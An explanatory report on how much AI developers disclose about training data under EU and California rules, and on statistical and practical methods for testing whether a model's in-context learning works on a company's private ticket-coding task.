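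Developers used to disclose more about their training data. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it reported that 60% of the training mix came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and 3% from Wikipedia. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no such figures.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was one of the areas companies were most secretive about. The fall probably exaggerates the change in disclosure, because the scoring also became stricter. The 2025 index set stricter requirements for several of its 100 indicators and scored some of the 13 companies for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

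### Why developers keep the data secret

Developers object to fuller disclosure most strongly on the grounds that it would help their competitors. Elon Musk's xAI told a court that California's disclosure law would "eviscerate" the protection of trade secrets, as Bloomberg Law reported in *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). The company argues that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect.

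This is a serious argument, because the choice of data affects how good a model is. The Olmo 3 team, for example, adjusted its mix after comparing small trial models. Users most need to know how much of each kind of text and task went into training, but that is also the information rivals would most like to have. A vague list of sources is safe to publish because it omits this detail, and the omission also makes it of little use to users.

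Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, reply that small teams have published good descriptions of their data, so rich companies could too. This shows that disclosure is affordable, but it doesn't fully answer xAI's argument, since a public research project has much less to lose by helping its rivals.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright lawsuits have also given developers an incentive to disclose less. Publishers can use a detailed list of sources to work out whom to sue and for what, which gives them a reason to want disclosure. In one case, Meta told magazine publishers that it had trained on only nine issues from a 17-year period, which the judge called "rather fanciful", as Law360 reported in *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

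Privacy and security are mainly reasons not to publish the text itself. Filters don't remove all the personal details from a large web crawl, and a public copy would let anyone search for those that remain. Someone who knew which websites a developer relied on could also plant misleading text there. In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave both safety and competition as reasons for withholding details of its training data.

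Secrecy about training data also makes a model's safety harder to check. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, points out in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed material that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), the group and several AI researchers also told a court that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination, which is the presence of test questions in the training data. A contaminated model's high score may partly reflect memory, which matters to users who choose a model by its scores.

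Developers could publish totals, such as the share of text in each language, without raising privacy or security concerns. Totals reveal nothing about individuals and give publishers little to sue over, though developers could still object that disclosing them would help competitors.

### The EU's public summary

Under the EU's AI Act, any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the rule. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

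The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that companies must fill in. It covers every stage of training and asks them to:

- choose one of three sizes for the text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion
- name the largest public datasets
- list the top 10% of the websites they crawled, ranked by the amount of content (less for small companies)
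- describe the languages, the user data and the synthetic data in general terms.

One of the Commission's aims is to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are. But it also wanted to protect trade secrets, and the form doesn't ask for the exact mix of sources. The size bands are so wide that Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens would fall in the same band as a collection of 2 billion, about 3,000 times smaller.

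The table shows how two leading developers filled in the form, based on OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages | Strong in English, "substantial" in the EU's official languages and others | Many, with lower volumes of some, such as Basque, Breton and Korean |
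| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl and unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face |
| Most-crawled websites | Types only, such as patent and government sites | Types only, such as maths sites, plus endings such as .com and .org |
| Purpose of synthetic data | Partly to add to scarce domains, languages, tasks and formats, none of them named | Not given |

A company that answers its customers in Breton would learn from Anthropic's summary that the model trained on comparatively little Breton, but not how little. The summary's short list of such languages also includes Korean, which has tens of millions more speakers than Breton.

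The heat-pump company would learn almost nothing about its ticket desk from either document. OpenAI says experienced professionals created training examples of "real-world knowledge work", which might include sorting support tickets. OpenAI may also train on ChatGPT conversations, depending on each user's settings, so the data could even contain another company's private codes. The summary gives no way to check either possibility. It also covers all later releases of GPT-6 Astra, although the Commission requires an update when new training data significantly change its content.

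Better compliance would help a little. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reports in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no company had named the specific websites it crawled, though the form calls for them. If a summary listed a forum for heat-pump owners, the company could at least assume the model had been trained on similar complaints. It still wouldn't know how many pages came from the forum, or whether anything in the data sorted complaints by who has to act on them.

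By early December, the lab had found 80 summaries and believed another 46 models should have one. In *GPAI Training Transparency*, its online tracker, GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 gets a C and a D+. Small open projects such as Pleias and the Swiss model Apertus have the best grades. But the lab is mainly interested in people whose writing or personal data ended up in a model, so even an A+ doesn't mean a user could judge how well the training data covers a task.

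Enforcement has only just begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). According to the AI Accountability Lab, the office is also investigating compliance with the rule on summaries.

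Stricter enforcement can't produce information that the form doesn't cover. Maynard, who compiled a dataset of the summaries, argues that the form lets any one summary reveal only a little, and that their value may lie in comparing them. The table shows that comparison has limits too, since both companies ticked the top band for text and named Common Crawl.

### California's training data law

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to publish a "high-level summary" of the systems' training data. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the law's 12 topics, which include the datasets' sources or owners, the kinds of data and number of data points they contain, and what they do for the system.

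In principle, this comes closer to what a user needs than the EU form does. A developer could comply by writing that it used about two million customer-service conversations to teach the model to sort requests, which the heat-pump company would find quite informative. But the law also accepts broad ranges, and developers have so far kept to broad categories. OpenAI's disclosure covers its systems together and lists public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data.

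California Attorney General Rob Bonta nevertheless defends the law by arguing that the disclosures help people choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), supports the law on similar grounds. The argument is reasonable for the disclosures the law might produce but much weaker for the present ones, since nobody can choose between two OpenAI models by reading a description that applies to both.

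The law may not survive in its current form. In December 2025, xAI sued, arguing that the law forces it to speak, takes its trade secrets and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, a federal judge refused to block enforcement against the company while the case continues. The appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that refusal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November.

At the hearing, a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The answer will affect how specific such disclosures can become. The disclosure requirement stands for now, but AB 2013 sets no penalties, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its unfair competition law.

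### Searching an open training set

A few developers go much further and publish the training data. If the heat-pump company switched to one of the Olmo models, the employee could use two free tools to search Olmo training data for anything like the ticket rule.

One is infini-gram, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024. It counts how often a phrase occurs in trillions of tokens, usually in well under a second. Its index lists every position in the training text, sorted like a dictionary by the words that begin there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. If the employee enters "send a technician", the search works roughly like this:

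1. The tool looks at the middle of the list and checks whether the phrase would come before or after the words there.
2. It discards the half that can't contain the start of the block and repeats the check until it reaches the first occurrence. For a list of 5.93 trillion positions, this takes about 43 steps.
3. It finds the last occurrence in the same way. The distance between the two gives the count.
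4. It retrieves some of the passages so that the employee can read them.

The other tool, OLMoTrace, came out in 2025 and starts from the model's reply. A reply of "T1" is too short to trace, so the employee asks for a reason. The model answers, "This looks like a sync problem, so ask the customer to reinstall the app." OLMoTrace then takes these steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur word for word in the training data, including the data from later stages.
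2. It keeps only the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the reply, because phrases like "so ask the" occur everywhere.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the prompt and the reply.

The employee might get a page of forum posts telling people to reinstall an app that shows old data. This would be a useful clue, though not proof, that the model had treated the tank ticket as a software complaint. The OLMoTrace paper warns that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the reply.

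### Why a search can't measure coverage

The company's rule has no fixed wording. A search for "R2" would probably return unrelated text about Star Wars and statistics. A council's log that sorts road complaints by which crew has to go out might be excellent preparation for the ticket desk, yet never mention a pump, a tank or an invoice. Counting phrases would therefore overestimate coverage in some cases and underestimate it in others.

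An AI model could read a sample of the documents and record which tasks they contain, but it could easily miss rare tasks. The Olmo 3 team kept 9.7 billion web documents. If one in ten million of them contained an example of sorting messages by who has to act, there would be 970 examples, perhaps enough for a model trained on them to learn the task. A random sample of a million documents would have a 90% chance of containing none of them.

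Even an exact count would be hard to interpret. GPT-J made far more mistakes with rare numbers, although those still appeared millions of times in its training data. If in-context learning works by task selection, the employee would also have to count competing rules, such as sorting by subject, because what matters is how common the private rule is compared with them.

The later stages of training add a complication, because a small amount of data can have a large effect there. About 10,000 exercises, followed by reinforcement learning, nearly doubled one Qwen model's score on tasks with unfamiliar documents. Those exercises would be a tiny share of any count of the training data, since pretraining uses trillions of tokens. In reinforcement learning, the model also learns partly from its own answers, which don't exist until training is under way. A developer can publish the exercises and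 the scoring rules, but these don't show what the model learned from them.

Finally, models can combine things they learned separately. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the problems in a language with very little public code once it could write helper programs in Python. Disclosing a low count of training data for that language would have given users the wrong impression of what the model could do.

Researchers benefit much more from open data. They can check across hundreds of tasks whether accuracy rises with frequency in the training data, as the GPT-J study did for numbers. They can also test whether a model succeeds at a "new" task only because its training data contained something similar.

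For most companies, open training data alone is probably a poor reason to choose a weaker model. If a closed model sorts the tickets better in a test, the employee gains little from being able to look up the other model's training text.

### Documents written for users

Some documentation is meant to help people decide what to use a model or dataset for. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets for datasets", modelled on the sheets that list the operating conditions of electronic parts. One question on a datasheet is whether there are tasks people should not use the dataset for. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that list a model's intended uses, its unsuitable uses, and its accuracy for different groups and conditions.

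The idea suited the models of the time, most of which did one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs. The developer of a chatbot can't list every task that someone might describe in a prompt, but listing languages is easier because there are far fewer of them.

Meta's 2023 documents for Llama 2 are an example of useful disclosure. Meta reported that 89.7% of the training text was in English and 0.17% was in German, the next most common human language. It warned that the model might not be suitable for other languages, and the model card listed their use as out of scope. A company with German customers could easily tell from this that it should be careful with the model.

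Percentages can also make coverage look worse than it is. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, so the 0.17% that was German comes to about 3.4 billion tokens, more than most people read in a lifetime. A user would still need to know how well the model handles German.

Accuracy figures are a more direct answer to that, and they don't reveal any training data. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered 85.5% of a set of exam questions correctly in English and 62.0% in Telugu. Current models do much better, but a company with customers in Telugu-speaking India would still want to see figures like these. They cover only the tasks the developer chose to test, though, and a model that is good at exam questions in Telugu can still be poor at sorting Telugu tickets.

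The most useful addition for the ticket desk might be a list of the exercises used in the later stages of training, with a rough number for each type. Open-data developers already publish enough for others to compile one. Closed developers could presumably publish one without exposing personal data or individual copyrighted works, but this is also the disclosure they have the strongest competitive reason to oppose. The list would show whether the model had been trained to sort messages, but not whether that training carries over to a rule the model has to infer from six tickets.

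### Guessing from public counts

Users can also estimate from public sources how much of a language the training data is likely to contain. For a programming language, they can count the public GitHub projects that use it, as the researchers did for Brainfuck and similar languages. For a human language, the number of Wikipedia articles gives a rough idea.

These proxies are easy to obtain but not very accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on ciphers, for example, only partly matched how common each shift was in public web text. Research that Orr cites shows that crawlers may over-represent older, well-linked, English-language sites. OpenAI also generates extra data for areas where ordinary data are scarce. A programming language with few projects on GitHub may be one for which a developer chose to add data, so public counts may become less reliable as synthetic data grow.

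The proxy works best for private material. The heat-pump company has never published its codes, so the prompt has to supply the whole rule. A user can work that out without a search tool, but it doesn't show whether the model has learned similar rules elsewhere.

### Does documentation change what people do?

Some evidence suggests that professionals use documentation when they have it. Karen Boyd reported an experiment in 2021 in which 23 machine-learning engineers worked with a dataset that had deliberate ethical problems. The eleven who received a datasheet consulted it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others. The experiment was small, and the engineers were building models rather than prompting one.

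A larger 2024 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The sections developers most often left empty included those on limitations and evaluation. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a poor card or none, and downloads tended to rise afterwards. This suggests that people found the models easier to trust or understand, but it doesn't show that anyone avoided an unsuitable use, which is the change that matters for unfamiliar tasks.

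Ordinary chatbot users, such as an employee with a queue of tickets, are less likely than engineers to read such documents. Even AI Accountability Lab researchers who were looking for the EU summaries had great difficulty finding them. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act.

A warning next to the answer would probably have more effect, since people were better at judging answers when the wording reflected the model's uncertainty. But to show one, a developer would have to recognise from the prompt that the task is unfamiliar, and six coded tickets look much the same whether the rule behind them is common or rare.

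## How can a user or developer test whether in-context learning works on a task?

The most reliable test is to give the model a few hundred cases that have known answers and were not in the prompt, and to score rare cases separately from common ones. A test with ten or twenty cases can expose a severe failure, but it can't show that errors are rare. Methods that estimate accuracy without known answers help a user decide which cases to check, but they can't show whether a model is following a private rule.

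### Choosing the test cases

The heat-pump company has thousands of old coded tickets, so it could build a held-out test quickly. Some of the old codes may be wrong, though, especially on tricky tickets such as a sensor fault that looked like an app problem. Someone who knows the rule should code the test tickets again without looking at the old codes. Where the two codes differ, a technician's report may show which is right.

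It is best to code the tickets before anyone writes a prompt, because an employee who has already seen the model answer T1 for the tank ticket may find T1 reasonable and accept it. If two people code the same tickets independently, the company also learns how clear its rule is. If they agree on only 92% of tickets, it hardly matters whether a model scores 92% or 95%.

The test tickets should come from different customers than the demonstrations. A customer with a noisy pump may write three times in a week, and a model can code the third ticket correctly just by copying the code from the first.

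A random sample usually contains too few rare cases to measure accuracy on them. If 5% of tickets are unfamiliar, 200 random tickets include only about ten of them. If the model gets five of those ten right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on unfamiliar tickets is 24% to 76%. If the company instead tests 100 unfamiliar tickets and the model gets 50 right, the interval narrows to between 40% and 60%.

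The company can look for tickets on which its own rule departs from the obvious one, though it can't look up which tickets are unfamiliar to the model. An employee could ask the model to sort a thousand old tickets by subject (hardware, administration or software), then pick out those whose company code doesn't match. This would find the stale-temperature ticket, because it is about the app but has the code R2. The search would miss tickets that are unusual in other ways, such as raw fault logs or messages in Breton, so these need their own test groups.

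### How many cases are enough?

Suppose an employee tries ten tickets and the model gets them all right. The model could still be wrong fairly often, because one that is right only 80% of the time would get all ten right in about 11% of trials (0.8¹⁰). With twenty tickets, that model would get them all right in only about 1% of trials, but a model that is right 90% of the time would still do so in about 12%.

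The same arithmetic gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with a perfect score. If the true error rate is e, the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives an upper bound with 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n for larger tests:

| Cases, all answered correctly | Error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
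| 300 | 1% |

A company that can tolerate one wrong code in 100 needs about 300 test tickets with no errors to show that the model is good enough, and more if the model makes any.

Most tests do turn up some mistakes, and the user then needs a range around the score. The usual formula is

p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of right answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. When every answer is right, the square root is zero, so the formula implies complete certainty even after three tickets. In their simulations with 100 cases, ranges that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

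They recommend either the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, both of which take a line or two of code. For 20 right answers out of 20, both give a range of about 84% to 100% for the true accuracy. The error rate could therefore be as high as 16%, slightly more than the 14% in the table, because these intervals also allow for error at the other end of the range. For 45 right out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 79% to 96%.

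All these formulas assume that the cases are independent. If 100 tickets come from ten hotels and the model misreads everything one caretaker writes, the errors cluster and the true range is wider than the formulas give. Bowyer and colleagues found that only a Bayesian method that models the clusters gave reliable ranges for small tests of this kind.

A small test can reveal a bad model much more reliably than it can confirm a good one. A model that is right half the time has only about a 5% chance of getting eight or more out of ten, so it makes sense to start with ten tickets on which the company's code and the subject disagree. If the model gets five of them wrong, the employee can improve the prompt before anyone codes another 200.

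*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The uncertainty range for the wider population is larger, because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the fixed set but not on the wider population. The company wants to know how accurate the model will be on next month's tickets, so it needs the larger range.

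Running each ticket several times may also help. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were fairly consistent between runs on questions about tables, but on logic questions they more often got the same question right in one run and wrong in another. If the model keeps changing its code for a ticket, the employee knows to check that ticket by hand.

### Comparing prompts with a simple baseline

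A score of 90% means little if a much simpler method would reach 92%. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, finds the old ticket most similar to the new one, perhaps by counting shared words, and copies its code. An even simpler method gives every ticket the most common code. These comparisons are worth making because conventional methods beat the average prompt on three of the five artificial tasks where de Wynter ran them.

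The company should also compare prompts with and without demonstrations. A zero-shot prompt has to state the rule. With made-up numbers, the results might look like this:

| Method | 100 familiar tickets | 100 unfamiliar tickets | Expected on the current mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common code | 45 | 30 | 44.3% |
| Nearest neighbour among 2,000 old tickets | 90 | 60 | 88.5% |
| Six demonstrations | 98 | 50 | 95.6% |
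| Written rule, no demonstrations | 96 | 78 | 95.1% |
| Written rule and 100 demonstrations | 98 | 84 | 97.3% |

The last column assumes that 5% of tickets are unfamiliar. With that mix, six demonstrations score slightly higher than the written rule, but they do far worse on unfamiliar tickets. If hotels raise the unfamiliar share to 40%, the written rule would score 88.8% and the six demonstrations 78.8%. The company can calculate these scores without a new test, as long as the new unfamiliar tickets resemble the old ones.

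Nearest neighbours also did better than six demonstrations on unfamiliar tickets, with 60 right against 50. To see whether this could be chance, the employee should compare the methods ticket by ticket. Suppose 25 tickets were right only with nearest neighbours and 15 only with the demonstrations. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the difference isn't conclusive. Bowyer and colleagues recommend this paired comparison because a hard ticket is usually hard for both methods, so comparing them on the same tickets removes some of the noise.

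Trying many prompts creates a different problem, because the best prompt's test score can overstate its accuracy. Suppose each of ten prompts is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If the employee tests each on 20 tickets, there is about a 90% chance that at least one gets 18 or more right. The employee would then pick that prompt and expect at least 90% accuracy from it. To avoid this, the company can use one set of tickets to improve the prompt and save another for a single final test.

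A team should also keep a record of each version of the prompt. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the EU through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends noting what changed, why, and how it affected the results. A manager can then see whether a score of 97% came from the second prompt or the fortieth.

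### Does the model follow the demonstrations or its habits?

A model can score well on familiar tickets by sorting them by subject. A tester can detect such habits by changing a convention and checking whether the answers change with it. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) did this with problems such as 51(?)36, where the demonstrations added the two numbers and then added 1. The right answer is 88, while ordinary addition gives 87. With no demonstrations, the model's response was a request for the rule. With demonstrations, it used ordinary addition at first and followed the new rule only when given more of them.

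The employee on the ticket desk could swap R2 and T1 in every demonstration. If the model keeps giving the old codes, something other than the demonstrations determines its answers. But passing this test doesn't show that in-context learning works on the task, because a model that sorts by subject would swap the codes too.

Pairs of similar tickets are more informative:

| Ticket | Right code |
|---|---|
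| The app shows yesterday's temperature. | R2 |
| The app shows the temperature in Fahrenheit. | T1 |
| Please move my service visit to Friday. | K7 |
| Please tell me who is coming on Friday. | T1 |

Both tickets in each pair have the same subject but need different codes. A model that sorts by subject gives both the same code, so it can't get a whole pair right. The employee can write twenty such pairs in an hour and count how many the model gets completely right. Invented tickets tend to be clearer than real ones, so this test should supplement the real tickets.

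If the prompt contains the written rule, the employee can change one part of it, for example by stating that moving a visit no longer requires a new invoice. The codes for moved visits should then change from K7 to T1, and all other codes should stay the same. The employee can also reword the prompt and reorder the demonstrations. De Wynter warns that results from a few prompts may not represent how well a model can do a task.

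### Retesting after a change

A company needs different tests for a new model version and for a new kind of customer. If the developer updates the model, the company can run the old test tickets again and compare the answers. But if hotels start writing in, those tickets can't show how well the model handles hotels' questions, because none of them came from a hotel, so someone has to code new tickets that did.

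A small monthly sample can catch a large drop in accuracy. Suppose an employee codes 30 random tickets a month and raises an alarm if the model gets four or more wrong. If accuracy stays at 95.6%, a false alarm occurs in about 4% of months. If accuracy falls to 78.8%, the check catches the drop within a month about 91% of the time. The check would often miss a fall to 90%, because detecting a smaller drop requires a larger sample or several months of results.

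The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping test questions or their answers private, so they don't end up in training data. The company should therefore keep its answer key out of the chat window, particularly if the developer may train on conversations.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Coding tickets takes time, so researchers have tried to estimate a model's accuracy from its answers alone. This can't always work. Imagine a second company that receives the same tickets and uses the same six demonstrations, but sorts by subject, with an exception for stale temperatures. The model gives both companies the same answers with the same confidence, but its answer of T1 is right for the tank ticket only at the second. A method that uses only the tickets and answers must therefore give both companies the same accuracy estimate.

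Every label-free method therefore relies on an assumption about how right and wrong answers differ, as *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) points out. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, assumed that the relationship between confidence and accuracy carries over from one task to another. Their method has four steps:

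1. Run the model on many tasks with known answers and record its confidence in each answer.
2. For each task, sort the confidence scores from lowest to highest and note the model's true accuracy.
3. Train a small program to predict the accuracy from the sorted scores.
4. Run the model on a new task without known answers and let the program predict its accuracy.

"Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data" tested its method for estimating accuracy on 91 datasets with four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the estimate was as good as one from 40 labelled cases. It matched 128 labelled cases in the best settings and only 8 in the worst. Average errors ranged from about 2.5 to 11 percentage points. In four of the twelve settings, a simpler estimate, such as the model's average confidence or its average accuracy on other tasks, did better.

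The method was much less useful for choosing a prompt. The prompts it picked beat the average prompt in only seven of the twelve settings, and on average they achieved 15.6% of the improvement the best prompt would have brought.

These results are hard to apply to the ticket desk. All the tasks were question answering, and none of the models had been instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning can make a model's confidence less reliable. The method also needs the model's probabilities, which a chat window doesn't show. Most importantly, the method assumes that confidence means the same thing on a new task as on other tasks, and a private rule may break that assumption. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that confidence no longer reliably tracks accuracy when the data shift, and that models may even agree more while being consistently wrong.

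A later method, *Learning to Evaluate* (2026), predicts accuracy from the differences between the new data and the model's training data. Users of closed models can't make this comparison because they can't see the training data, but a developer could make it for them and report only the accuracy estimate. A company that fine-tunes its own model could also measure how far the new data is from its fine-tuning data.

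### Agreement between answers

An employee can also ask the same question in several ways and see whether the answers agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between a model's answers to estimate how likely they are to be right. When the language of the questions changed, the average gap between estimated confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's own probabilities. The method loses its formal guarantee after such a shift, but it still worked fairly well in these tests.

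Those tests used mathematics and quiz questions, where wrong answers can differ in many ways. On the ticket desk, five different prompts may all lead the model to sort by subject and so assign T1 to the tank ticket. Disagreement between prompts is more useful than agreement because it shows which tickets to check first.

Using several different models helps less than one might expect. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared the answers of 32 models on three tasks about how sentences relate to each other. Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, their 32 votes were worth only about two independent ones. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If errors have an average correlation of ρ, then k votes are worth

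k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0.48, 32 votes are worth two, and no number of additional models with the same correlation would raise this above 2.1.

Choosing models that make different mistakes can make a panel more accurate. Li and colleagues took panels of five or seven models and replaced at most two strong but similar members with models that were individually less accurate. This made the panels more varied and 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate, but they needed known answers to find the replacements.

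### Perplexity and drift

Perplexity can help find unfamiliar inputs. If a model gives the words of a ticket a geometric mean probability of 1 in 20, the ticket's perplexity is 20. Tickets with fault logs or rare jargon usually have higher perplexity than ordinary complaints, so an employee who can see the probabilities could set aside the highest-scoring tickets for checking.

Perplexity may not pick up subtler changes. Seegmiller and Preum found that it was similar for their shifted user prompts and for random samples. They suspect that the models were pretrained on so much text that they could predict most text well. MAUVE separated the samples much better. It turns texts into lists of numbers, groups similar ones together and compares how common each group is in each sample. Random samples scored 0.96 on average, while prompts from different periods scored 0.54.

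The company could use MAUVE to monitor its tickets in the following way:

1. Keep 1,000 tickets from the period of the last test.
2. Compare them with another 1,000 tickets from the same period to find the normal score.
3. Compare them with 1,000 new tickets each month or quarter.
4. If the score falls well below normal, code a sample of the new tickets and test the model again.

The MAUVE score doesn't measure how much accuracy has changed. It might fall every summer because customers write about cooling, even if the model handles those tickets well. It would also stay at its normal level if accuracy dropped because the rule had changed. For example, if the company stopped issuing new invoices for moved visits, customers would keep writing the same messages, but K7 would now be the wrong code for some of them.

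### Combining a few labels with an automatic grader

A company can also have a second model grade the first one's answers, then use a small labelled set to correct for the grader's mistakes. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) take this approach.

Suppose the labelled tickets show that the grader flags 80% of wrong codes, but also 5% of right ones. It then flags 12% of a few thousand unlabelled tickets. The estimated share of wrong codes is

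(12% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 9.3%.

This works only if the grader is about equally accurate on the labelled and unlabelled tickets. If it catches only 40% of the wrong codes on hotel tickets, the same 12% would mean 20% of the codes are wrong. A grader that also sorts by subject would make this kind of mistake, so the labelled set needs to include unfamiliar tickets.

Even when the correction works, it doesn't always reduce the need for human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) found that the correction gives more precise estimates than human labels alone only under some conditions. The advantage was greatest when the grader was accurate and about half the answers were wrong. It was smaller when few answers were wrong, which is when a company would most like to use fewer human labels.

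A few well-chosen labels can make the grader more accurate. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested graders that rate how relevant a document is to a search. With 16 human labels per topic, agreement with human graders rose by 0.10 to 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Labelling the three documents that a search engine ranked highest made almost no difference. The labels probably helped by showing where people set the boundaries between grades, which written guidelines often don't specify. For the ticket desk, this suggests labelling borderline tickets for each code, not just the first few that come in.

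### Checking answers with tools

A computer can check some answers without a person, by running a program, recalculating a sum or looking up an address. Such checks are a large part of why coding agents did so well in unfamiliar programming languages.

Many tools check only part of an answer. A short script could confirm that every reply is R2, K7 or T1, but it would not catch a wrong choice among them for the tank ticket. A better tool would let the model look up the pump's readings. If the flow meter shows running water while the app shows an empty tank, a sensor is probably broken, and the ticket needs R2. Someone would have to build this connection, so the method would lose some of the appeal of taking only a few minutes to set up.

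No technician visits the T1 customers, so the company could also phone 50 of them at random two weeks later and ask whether the problem was solved. The calls would take about a day and would uncover errors that nobody would otherwise report.

### What developers can do

Developers know what they trained a model on, so they are in the best position to test it on unfamiliar tasks. They could take common tasks, change a convention that almost never varies in their training data, and publish the model's accuracy on both versions with 0, 10 and 100 demonstrations. Users would learn roughly how much accuracy to expect to lose and whether more demonstrations are likely to help. Developers wouldn't have to reveal the training data, but users would have to trust the developers' choice of tasks.

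Once public, such tests don't stay unfamiliar for long, because later models may train on them. An independent body can avoid this by keeping the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. Organisations can contribute their own datasets and receive a comparison of leading models in return, according to the PYMNTS trade-press report *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The first three tasks involve images, so the programme can't yet test models on support tickets.

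NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* also introduces draft guidance on testing, written for technical staff at organisations that use or develop models. The guidance probably won't reach an employee who is pasting tickets into a chat window. The chatbot could instead offer to hold back some of the pasted examples and test itself on them. With six tickets this would prove very little, but with 200 it would be useful and take almost no effort.

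Developers could also train models to point out when a task is unfamiliar or the demonstrations are ambiguous. For the ticket desk, a good reply would be, "These examples fit more than one rule. Does R2 mean a hardware problem or a visit?" One way to encourage such replies is to penalize wrong answers in training, because without a penalty, guessing always has a better expected score than saying "unsure". If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "unsure" scores 0, then answering has a better expected score than "unsure" only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

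This helps only if the model can detect when it might be wrong. Training on ambiguous examples could teach it to detect the kinds of ambiguity the developer thought of, but not others. The model could also become too cautious and ask so many questions that users stop reading them.

Users can test for both problems by allowing "unsure" as a fourth code. Suppose the model marks 60 of 1,000 tickets as unsure, including 30 of the 44 it would otherwise have got wrong. An employee then has to check 60 tickets by hand, and 14 errors remain. If only three of the 60 would have been wrong, the warnings are hardly better than picking tickets at random.

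### When right answers are expensive

At a minute per ticket, coding 300 tickets takes five hours. That is worth doing if the model will sort tickets for years, but not if the employee has only 80 to sort. The employee could then finish sooner by coding them all by hand, or by using the model's codes as a first draft and checking each one.

Other tasks cost far more to label. Bowyer and colleagues cite a collection of 510 contracts, annotated by law students and reviewed by experienced lawyers, whose labels cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. Few companies could afford that before trying out a prompt. For some tasks, such as forecasting next year's sales or judging a new research idea, the right answer may not be available when the user needs it.

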